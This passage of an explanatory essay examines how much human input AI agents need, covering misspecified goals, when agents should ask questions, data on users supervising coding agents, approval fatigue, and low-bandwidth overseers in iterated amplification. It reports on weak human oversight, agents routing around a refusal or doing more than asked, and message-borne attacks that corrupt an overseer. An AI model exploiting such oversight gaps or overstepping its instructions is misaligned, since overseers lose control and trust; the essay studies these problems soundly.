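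Signalling less often doesn't reduce the total number of bits the operator must send, because each signal has to carry proportionally more, and it lets the trolley's deviation grow between signals. A typist could send 100 bits in ten seconds, but after 100 doublings a one-centimetre deviation would be wider than the observable universe. The operator can provide less input only if the trolley's errors grow more slowly or the trolley corrects itself.

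Noise makes this harder because a late correction may be useless. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that over many noisy channels, the probability of a very large deviation falls only as a power of its size, however well the controller is designed.

The theorem is only an analogy for human guidance, so it doesn't show that an agent taking ten times as many decisions per signal needs signals ten times as long. It assumes that the controller knows the target and is unsure where the machine is, whereas an agent may know exactly what it has done and be unsure what its owner wants. Uncertainty about the owner's wishes also doesn't normally double at each step. In the earlier example of ten household questions, the robot needed no further bits after ten perfect answers, however long it worked.

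The theorem also assumes that whoever sends the signals can see the deviation, but an owner may not know that an agent has misunderstood her until it delivers its report. Nobody has measured how fast an agent's misunderstandings grow, and they may not grow in any regular way. According to the 2019 paper, even for machines, the problem changes fundamentally when the system isn't linear.

The analogy works best where mistakes build on each other. If a research agent misreads the question, it may choose the wrong sources, draw the wrong conclusions from them, and plan its next month around those conclusions. A one-word correction on the first day would have been enough, but by the end the owner has to say which parts of the work to keep. The agent also needs steady input if its work keeps raising new questions about the owner's wishes. If one decision in twenty depends on a new yes/no question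 whose two answers are equally likely, she has to supply an average of 0.05 bits per decision, whether she answers the questions one by one or in advance.

### When the signal covers only part of what matters

Even without noise or drift, an agent can make its owner worse off by doing exactly what she asked for, if she mentioned only some of what she values.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a world with limited resources, where a person cares about $L$ features but gives an agent a goal that covers only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. They derive the exact conditions under which pursuing any such incomplete goal indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

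For example, suppose a robot works 16 hours a week, and its owner cares about the hours it spends cleaning, $x$, and tending her plants, $y$. Each doubling of either is worth one point to her, so her utility is $\log_2 x + \log_2 y$. The robot currently cleans for four hours and tends the plants for 12. She asks it to clean more and doesn't mention the plants.

| Hours cleaning | Hours on the plants | Her utility |
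|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 15.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 15.99 | 0.01 | −2.6 |

At first the robot makes her better off, but past eight hours of cleaning it starts to make her worse off, and her loss grows without limit as the time for plants approaches zero. A less capable robot, or one that stopped early, would have moved only a few hours to cleaning and done no harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting how hard a system optimises.

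The result depends on what she values. If an hour of either job were always worth one point, her utility would be 16 however the robot divided its time. If the worst outcome were a few dead plants worth four points, she could lose at most four points. So an incomplete goal isn't always disastrous, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show when it is.

They also show that two changes can lead to better outcomes. One is to let the goal refer to everything in the world, including things the person didn't list. For example, she could ask the robot to clean more while changing everything else as little as possible. The other is to let her update the goal over time.

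In the plant example, an update helps if it comes early enough. If she checks after the robot has moved four hours, she finds both jobs in balance and can tell it to stop. After eight hours she is no better off than when she started, and beyond that she is worse off. To save the plants, she also has to notice them before they die, and the robot has to act on what she says. A more powerful agent could move the same hours in one afternoon, so she would have to check more often to catch it at the same point. The right interval therefore depends on how much the agent changes between signals, which clock time measures poorly.

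*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggests that people can't avoid giving updates by writing a complete goal at the start. It compares the problem to employment contracts, which never cover everything an employer cares about, and treats the gaps as a basic feature of such arrangements, not merely a result of poor engineering. Employees fill many of these gaps with their community's sense of what is wrong, and the paper argues that robots will need to do the same. People would then need to give fewer updates, but only about preferences that are widely shared.

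### When is a question worth asking?

So far the person has decided when to send a signal. An agent can often do this better, because it knows which decisions it is unsure about. It should ask if the answer is likely to improve its actions by more than the question costs. If $a$ is an action with utility $U(a)$, $q$ is the answer and $c$ is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid q]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] > c.$$

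The first term is what the agent expects to achieve if it hears the answer before acting, and the second is what it expects to achieve if it acts immediately.

Suppose a wrong cleaning product costs the owner 10 points and a question costs her half a point. If the robot is 90% sure that she wants soap, acting without asking loses one point on average, so it should ask. At 96% it loses only 0.4 points, so it should go ahead. But if it will use the same product on the next ten tables before she sees any of them, it would lose four points on average, and the question is worth asking again. With $H$ decisions resting on the answer, a probability $p$ of being right and a loss $d$ for each mistake, a reliable answer is worth its cost when

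$$H(1-p)d > c.$$

With these costs, the robot needs to be 95% sure to go ahead with one table, 99.5% sure for ten, and 99.95% sure for a hundred. A more autonomous agent therefore needs to be more certain before it starts, even though it asks fewer questions per decision.

An answer is useless if it can't change what the robot does, however many bits it carries. The owner may have a clear favourite between two identical-looking sponges that clean equally well, but if she wouldn't mind the other one, asking wastes her time. An unreliable answer may also fail to change the robot's choice. If the robot is 96% sure about soap and she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, hearing "spray" raises the probability of spray to only 27%. The robot would still use soap, so asking her just once doesn't help.

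### Asking less often without stopping

This rule applies to one question at a time. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies an agent that can keep asking a person questions indefinitely. Each of the agent's actions has two possible outcomes. The agent doesn't know how likely each outcome is or how much the person likes it, and it never sees the reward it has earned. It can learn how likely the outcomes are by acting, but it can learn the person's preferences only by asking, and it loses one point for each question.

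They measure regret, the total number of points the agent loses compared with always taking the best action. If regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions $T$, the agent never gets any better on average. They show that this happens with three natural strategies:

- **Asking at regular intervals.** The agent keeps paying for answers long after it has learned enough.
- **Learning first and then never asking again.** However long the learning phase, there is some chance that the agent picked the wrong action, and it then repeats that mistake forever.
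- **Thompson sampling.** This popular method picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. Asking always costs a point and never earns any, so it is never the best action. The agent never asks, learns nothing about the person's preferences, and ends up choosing at random.

Jeon and Van Roy think that companies follow the second strategy when they collect human feedback, train a model on it, and then release the model. Repeating that cycle at fixed intervals would reintroduce the drawback of the first strategy.

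The method they favour, information-directed sampling, chooses how often to ask by minimising

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret})^2}{\text{information gained}}.$$

Suppose that early on, acting loses 0.3 points and provides 0.01 bits, while asking loses 1.8 points (one for the question, and 0.8 that the best action would have earned) and provides 0.5 bits. Later the agent has learned more, so acting loses only 0.03 points and an answer provides only 0.05 bits. The ratio then depends on how often it asks:

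| Stage | Never asks | Asks one time in six | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 9 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Later | 0.09 | 6.3 | 65 |

Early on, the agent does best by asking for human input about one time in six. Later, it should ask only if its own actions start to look worse or an answer starts to look more informative.

Jeon and Van Roy prove that with this method, regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$. In simulations with 16 actions, averaged over ten random problems, it seemed to grow only as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. Agents that spent the first 3,200 or 16,000 steps learning accumulated far more regret, and still sometimes failed to find the best action. Since each question adds at least one point of regret, the number of questions can't keep growing faster than regret. If the $\sqrt{T}$ pattern holds, an agent that takes 100 times as many decisions needs at most about ten times as many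 questions in the long run. A more autonomous agent needs more human input in total, but the amount per decision falls towards zero.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from a very simple model. The person's preferences never change, every question carries the same penalty, and no mistake loses more than one point. If her preferences changed every year, it would make sense for the agent to ask regularly. An agent that could do serious damage, such as starting a kitchen fire, shouldn't learn by trial and error what she objects to.

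### Asking often enough to meet a target

People may find it easier to say how often they want a robot to succeed than to quantify the burden of an interruption. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo, a method that starts from a target success rate. A language model proposes several possible actions, and KnowNo keeps the plausible ones. If only one is left, the robot does it, and if there are more, it asks a person to choose.

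KnowNo decides which options are plausible with conformal prediction, a statistical method that works even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. In its standard form, it goes like this for a 90% target:

1. Collect 99 example situations for which people have identified the right action.
2. Record the probability that the model gave to the right action in each one, and sort these from lowest to highest.
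3. Take the tenth lowest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.22.
4. In a new situation, keep every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.22.

If the new situation is drawn in the same way as the examples, the robot keeps the right action among its options at least 90% of the time. If the model gives soap 0.55, wax 0.30 and spray 0.15, the robot keeps soap and wax and asks its owner to choose. If the model gives soap 0.85, the robot uses soap without asking.

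A model that often gives the right action a low probability will have a low threshold, so more options pass it and the robot asks its owner more often. A worse model therefore takes more of the owner's time, but the robot still meets its target. Conformal prediction also keeps the average number of passing options small, which helps the robot avoid needless questions.

The target is an average, so a robot can meet it while failing most of the time in some rare kind of situation. It also counts every failure equally, whereas the ask-or-act rule accounts for how bad each mistake would be. A 90% success rate per decision is also low for an autonomous agent. If errors are independent, the agent needs a success rate of about 99% on each decision to get ten in a row right 90% of the time, which means a lower threshold and more questions.

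The success rate also depends on the person choosing correctly when the robot asks. If it asks her about half of its decisions and she gets a tenth of those wrong, its success rate could fall from 90% to about 85%. Feng and colleagues worry that users who mainly approve an agent's actions will stop paying attention and accept whatever it proposes. The robot would then interrupt her just as often but learn less from each answer.

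## How much input do people give AI agents now, and what does it carry?

Most of the evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from coding agents, which read files, write code and run commands. The company that runs such an agent can often record each time a user types a request, approves an action or presses stop. Anthropic has published several sets of figures on its coding agent, Claude Code.

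### Forty-five seconds at a time

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. It measures how long Claude Code worked in each turn, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled.

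The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that people were giving the models less autonomy than the models could handle. That may be right, but minutes are a poor measure of autonomy. A faster model makes the same decisions in less time, and waiting for a slow program can lengthen a turn without adding any decisions.

Counting actions comes closer to measuring autonomy as the number of decisions an agent makes per human signal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts them in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each user prompt led to about ten actions on average, sometimes over 100. A language model also judged who made the decisions in each session. By its judgments, users made on average about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as finished)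 but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change and which commands to run).

Claude Code wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. A user reading at an ordinary adult speed of about 240 words a minute would need ten minutes to read all of that, far longer than the agent spends on a typical turn.

### What changes with experience

Claude Code used to require approval before each action by default, though users could switch this off. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users who had completed around ten sessions.

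Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. Another possible explanation is that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The figures on automatic approval also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differed from casual ones from the start, which could also explain the pattern.

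Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This could be because the models were getting better at guessing what people wanted, but staff may also have been learning to write better requests.

These studies cover one company's models and mostly software work, where people can test the result. Claude also did much of the classifying, because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions. In one check, it sometimes reported that a person was involved when nobody was. The February study also found that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, and this error makes both figures upper limits.

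### What the agent stops to ask

Claude Code also stops on its own to consult the user. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The table lists the most common reasons it stopped and the kind of information each reply would mainly supply.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | What the reply mainly supplies |
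|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | A preference |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | What the user meant |
| To get a password or other access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | A yes or no |

When a user chooses among three equally likely approaches, the agent gets 1.6 bits of information about the user's goal. A password the user supplies might contain 50 bits but reveal nothing about that goal. So we can't infer how much an agent learns about the user's goal from the number of questions it asks.

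Users also interrupt Claude Code for various reasons. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude Code was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

### Ninety-seven per cent approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

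The company also had a research firm hire 1,053 testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was about to make an automated check the default on several plans, in place of the user's approval, and its post defended the change by arguing that the check is safer than human review. The company therefore had a reason to choose comparisons in which people do badly.

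The 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness on its own. If 1% of commands were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them. The experiment is better evidence, but the testers worked in a test environment with no projects of their own to lose. That may have made them less careful than they would be at work, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that attention fades, though testers who click through quickly would also be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

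### How many bits is a yes worth?

With a rejection rate of $r$, a yes-or-no answer can carry at most $H(r)$ bits, by the entropy formula used earlier for noisy answers.

| Signal | How often the user objects | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a permission prompt | 3% | 0.19 |
| Interrupting a turn or letting it run, new users | 5% | 0.29 |
| Interrupting a turn or letting it run, experienced users | 9% | 0.44 |
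| Accepting or rejecting a plan | 39% | 0.96 |

Approving or rejecting a plan can therefore carry five times as much information as answering a permission prompt. These figures leave out anything the user types, which could add far more. They are also upper limits on what the choice itself conveys, because a user who rejected 39% of plans at random would produce the same 0.96 bits but tell the agent nothing.

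To find out how much an answer reveals about danger, we would need to know how often users see dangerous commands and how often they stop them. As an illustration only, suppose that 1% of commands are dangerous. Suppose also that users reject 3% of all commands, like Anthropic's real users, and 13.6% of dangerous ones, like its paid testers. This mixes two samples that may not behave alike. To make the total come to 3%, users must reject about 2.9% of safe commands. The information in an answer about whether the command is dangerous is then

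$$H(0.03) - \big[0.01\,H(0.136) + 0.99\,H(0.029)\big] \approx 0.0015 \text{ bits.}$$

A perfect reviewer would supply $H(0.01)$, or 0.08 bits, per answer, so these users supply about 2% of that. When they approve a command, the probability that it is dangerous falls only from 1% to 0.89%. If they stopped 5% of dangerous commands, as the testers did late in a session, and still rejected 3% of all commands, each answer would carry less than 0.0001 bits.

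### Approval fatigue

People who have to answer too many prompts stop paying attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue. Some people turn off prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The 97% approval rate excludes actions that ran without a prompt.

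*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt lacked the information they needed to make a proper decision (some reports fell into both groups). Some users had chosen automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Incident reports can't show how often careful users prevented problems, because people don't report problems that never happened.

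The 31 uninformative prompts limit how well users can judge the danger, however much attention they pay. A user who sees "python3 setup.py" knows that a script is about to run, but the prompt doesn't show what it does. By the data processing inequality, her answer can't carry more information about the danger than the prompt and her other knowledge give her. If she can't open the script, or doesn't have time, she has to guess.

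*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information. Plans and previews of file changes give much more. This may partly explain why users reject so many more plans than commands. Plans also depend more on taste. A user might have strong views on whether to rewrite a program or patch it, but few people have a preference about the command that lists the files in a folder.

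One remedy is to ask less often. The same paper cites Anthropic's report that Claude Code showed 84% fewer permission prompts when it could act without asking inside a sandbox, an isolated area where commands can do little damage. If 1% of the original prompts were for dangerous commands, and the sandbox removed only prompts for safe ones, about 6% of the remaining prompts would be for dangerous commands. A perfect answer would then carry 0.34 bits instead of 0.08.

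Approvals and refusals are also easy to misread. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. After a refusal, agents usually look for another way to do the same thing. This helps if the user objected only to the method, but if she objected to the aim, the agent has misunderstood her. Some participants also found that agents stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked, which no answer to a permission prompt would have prevented.

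### Can people find the mistakes afterwards?

If people can't check an agent's every action, they might check its finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested how well this works in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent used a web browser to answer questions and kept a record of its steps.

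In one task, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common mistake, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price.

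The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the last study, participants judged answers, half of which were wrong, with this display and with an ordinary record of the agent's steps. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary record, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful difference. Participants found errors faster with the new display, but they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record.

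The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. Since half of the answers were wrong, a perfect verdict would have carried one bit of information about whether an answer was right. Participants' verdicts carried about 0.2 bits with the ordinary record and 0.35 with the new display, or 20% to 35% of the available information, compared with 2% in the illustration about permission prompts. But each verdict took nearly four minutes, and the samples were too small for precise estimates.

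Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. They could check a sum or compare a screenshot with the text, but they found it harder to notice a better source that the agent had never opened.

### Three times as much code to review

Companies face the same problem on a larger scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it goes in. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

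| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Pull requests grew 3.1 times and reviewers 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

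The number of pull requests with human comments rose about 1.7 times, because the total grew 3.1 times while the share with comments fell from 39% to 21%. People were therefore giving more feedback overall, but on a smaller fraction of the work. The pull requests were also larger, so comments covered an even smaller share of the code.

The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that the reversal rate could fail to reflect slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also unusual, with unlimited AI budgets and a target that rewarded output. Compared with other work by the same developer in the same month, AI-written pull requests were no less likely to get a human review after the target was set, and they received about 9% more human comments.

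*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that someone other than the author formally reviewed less than 30% of pull requests from developers who run fleets of agents on open-source AI projects, compared with about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. Much of this gap isn't due to agents, because only about 50% of the fleet operators' pull requests were reviewed this way in early 2024, before they had such tools.

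People at AI companies still step in on longer jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on the coding agents that its research staff use. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. Even if staff had spent all their time supervising, they would have had only about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

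OpenAI concludes that agents still need a lot of steering on complex tasks. The figure doesn't quite show this, because some tasks might have succeeded without the intervention. It also doesn't show how much the person said, which could have been one word or a page of corrections.

### Do agents ask when a request is unclear?

People could supervise less closely if agents reliably asked about whatever they didn't know. Early coding agents rarely did. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) replaced detailed descriptions of 500 software problems with vague summaries, and the models didn't ask for the missing details unless they were explicitly prompted to interact.

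By 2026, how often agents asked users for input depended heavily on the model. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models in 100 sessions each on office tasks with incomplete instructions, and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions where GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, their first question came about halfway through the work on average, when they might already have done a lot of work based on a wrong assumption.

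Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask the right questions. They took 300 programming and database tasks and introduced three to five gaps or contradictions into each. For example, an agent might have to count "quick pit stops" in a database without being told how quick a stop must be. The agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about these gaps or contradictions. The table shows how often each model solved a task at least once in three attempts.

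| Model | Database tasks, nothing missing | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, nothing missing | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

Part of this large drop comes from the study's design, because an agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score. The researchers also kept only tasks that agents could rarely solve by guessing, so the results overstate how often agents fail on ordinary requests. Newer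 models have since replaced the ones they tested.

Only 26% to 57% of the questions, depending on the model and type of task, concerned a real gap. But if a requirement has 32 equally plausible meanings, a clear answer about which one is intended carries 5 bits, the most that 26 answers to permission prompts could carry in total.

An agent that asks questions only at the start will miss many gaps in a task, because they become visible only once the work is under way. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved only 11% of the gaps in database tasks when it could read the request but not look at the database. Gaps that appear late also make it harder to combine questions into one interruption, as some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants wanted.

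Models seem able to learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with a reward for relevant questions that covered the missing information. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database tasks. In AM-Bench, which tested newer models, Huang and colleagues found that how often agents asked for clarification varied more with the software that managed their tools and context than with the model.

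### Out of the loop, or higher up in it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents weaken people's ability to supervise them. Agents produce more material than anyone can read and interrupt people with prompts that become routine. People who stop doing the work themselves also lose the skill to spot mistakes in it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

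Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor oversight could feed back into training. A training method might assume that users stop 90% of dangerous commands, when they really stop 13.6%. With the numbers from the earlier illustration, it would put the chance that an approved command is dangerous at 0.1%, when the true figure is 0.89%. The agent would then learn from users' inattention that dangerous commands are acceptable.

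Testers paid less attention as a session went on, and people at He and colleagues' company comment on a falling share of code. Both findings support this account. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is less direct. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation and from people using AI to write or learn. None of the studies of coding agents described here measured whether users became worse at finding mistakes over the years.

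The more hopeful reading is that people are shifting their attention to the decisions where it helps most. They make most of the planning decisions, reject many plans, and interrupt more as they gain experience. In the June study, users whose requests showed the most expertise set off about 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices. Their sessions also reached verified success, such as passing tests, about twice as often. This fits the idea that a better description lets an agent do more work on its own, although Anthropic had a model judge expertise from the same sessions it used to measure success.

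This second reading seems more convincing for telling an agent what to build. A user who spends a minute on a plan can change hundreds of later actions, and her verdict on the plan is much harder to predict than another click on "approve". The first reading seems closer to the truth for catching rare and dangerous actions. A plan to tidy up a database won't mention that the agent will later delete the wrong table, and the user can't interrupt an action she doesn't notice. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

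It is also unclear how carefully people read the plans. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that research has not shown whether people who review an agent's code carefully are as careful with its requests for permission. Researchers could test how carefully people read plans by planting a serious flaw in one and counting how many people reject the plan because of it. Anthropic's testers saw a similar kind of trap, a dangerous command planted in a prompt.

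## Is it safer to show a human overseer less?

Some AI safety researchers have argued that it may be safer to show a human overseer very little, even though people checking agents' work miss many mistakes and the obvious remedy is to show them more of it. They were worried about future AI systems whose output could mislead the overseer or even turn her against the people she works for. The argument grew out of a training method called iterated amplification.

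### Splitting a question among copies

In amplification, an overseer answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving them to copies of an AI assistant. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a person who answers questions with the help of a model $M$. The model learns to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, the improved model becomes the person's new assistant, and the cycle repeats.

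Suppose an overseer has to decide whether a 200-page report is sound. At first she can delegate only simple questions to her assistant, such as whether a source exists. Once the assistant has learned to imitate her and her helpers working together, she can ask it about a whole chapter, and later about the whole report. With perfect imitation and unlimited training, the assistant would answer as an enormous tree of people consulting each other would.

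### Fifteen minutes or ten words

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) notes that discussions of this method involved two very different overseers. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each question, and reads as much as she can in that time. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only questions and assistants' answers that come from a small finite set. She can forward longer material to other copies of herself without looking at it.

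A low-bandwidth overseer would therefore never open the report. She might ask one copy whether the sources in the first half exist and ask another about the second half. Each copy would split its question again, until no copy had to look at more than a few words. A user who approves a coding agent's one-line commands also sees very little, but she has no copies checking the rest.

Paul Christiano, who developed iterated amplification, suggested how small the set might need to be. In *Universality and security amplification*, he felt "pretty safe" with $10^8$ inputs and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like $10^{30}$, and didn't know where in between the trouble would start. Taking base-2 logarithms gives about 27 and 100 bits. Saunders translated the two sizes into more familiar units:

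| | $10^8$ inputs | $10^{30}$ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 27 bits | 100 bits |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

The word counts are high estimates. At one bit per character, the estimate used earlier for typing, 27 bits is about five words. A person reads that much in about a second, and a high-bandwidth overseer can read roughly a thousand times as much in 15 minutes.

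With so few possible inputs, someone could record the overseer's response to each one and replace her with a lookup table. Christiano estimates that one person could go through about 200,000 queries a year, so 500 people could cover all $10^8$ in that time. Saunders concludes from this that anyone who doubts that a lookup table could do a task, even if consulted a huge number of times, should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

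### Keeping attacks out

Christiano calls a series of messages an attack if it makes an overseer stop cooperating. The attack might be a clever argument for sabotaging the project or, in Saunders's examples, blackmail or misleading philosophy. An adversary could hide an attack in the original question, or a copy could come across one by chance.

Attacks are more dangerous than random lapses. If one copy in a million misbehaves at random, the others can outvote it. But an argument that corrupts one copy will also corrupt the others that read it, just as an owner who misunderstands a question will answer it wrongly every time. A corrupted copy can also include the argument in its messages to other copies.

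Such a fault is more likely to start somewhere in a large group. If every overseer splits her question into 16, five rounds of splitting involve about 1.1 million copies. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of encountering an attack, the chance that at least one does is 67%. When messages are long, that one copy may be enough to spread the attack, but an attack that needs 100 bits won't fit into a 27-bit message.

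Christiano measures the complexity of a question $Q$ as $k(Q) = -\log_2 \mu(Q)$ bits, where $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that a person choosing questions at random, by any of several sensible methods, would choose $Q$. The same formula gives the number of bits an unlikely goal requires. Let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and $k_0$ the level below which questions are too simple to split further. If $k_0 < k_A$, a group can break any complicated question into pieces that are too simple to contain an attack. The group is then harder to attack than its members, and a group made of such groups should be harder still.

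This requires the pieces to be simpler than the whole. "When did this happen?" is simpler than a question about the causes of the Great Depression because it comes up more often, as part of answering many other questions. In Christiano's scheme, half of all random questions come from picking a larger question and then one of its $N$ parts. If $N = 16$, at least 32 equally likely questions must share a part before his calculation guarantees that the part is no more complicated than they are. For that guarantee, the part must leave out about $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits of information about the question it came from. Christiano says this can't be the right definition of complexity and hopes for a better one.

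Neither $10^8$ nor $10^{30}$ comes from an experiment. Christiano reasons that a team of ten could test two million queries a year, and that by looking for attacks deliberately they might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance. They could therefore match a check of $10^8$ random queries in between a few weeks and five years. Matching $10^{30}$ would take $5 \times 10^{20}$ years even at the most optimistic rate. The larger number is worrying mainly because nobody could check that many queries. An attack on a careful person might take far more than 100 bits, in which case narrowing the channel gives up a lot for little protection.

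### What people know but can't explain

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who discussed these proposals with Christiano on AI forums, gave translation as an example of what would be lost with the narrow channel. A fluent translator has learned from many examples how French sentences correspond to English ones, but she may be able to access this knowledge only by translating. If she sees only two words at a time, she can't use most of it or write it down for the other copies.

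Christiano accepts that, in his proposal, the group would translate worse as the pieces got smaller, and might end up knowing no French and recommending a dictionary. He thinks this could be acceptable if the group can still reason about anything, given enough copies, and learns to use outside experts safely. That moves part of the security problem to the use of experts, because someone still has to decide how far to trust the translator.

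Saunders concludes that a low-bandwidth system wouldn't really learn to reason from humans. People would have to work out explicit methods of reasoning, and the AI would learn those. The difference is partly one of degree, since an overseer with only 15 minutes also has to spell out a lot when she delegates. But she can still apply common sense to a summary of the whole problem.

Splitting a task can also introduce dangers that no single piece contains. Saunders gives the example of asking what action a user wants. An overseer might split this into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" Each question seems harmless, but answering one and then the other makes the system optimise a rough model of what the user wants, which is why the cleaning robot neglected the plants. With a low-bandwidth overseer, researchers would have to understand such problems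 in advance, because nobody in the group sees enough to notice that the plan has gone wrong.

### Settling an argument with one pixel

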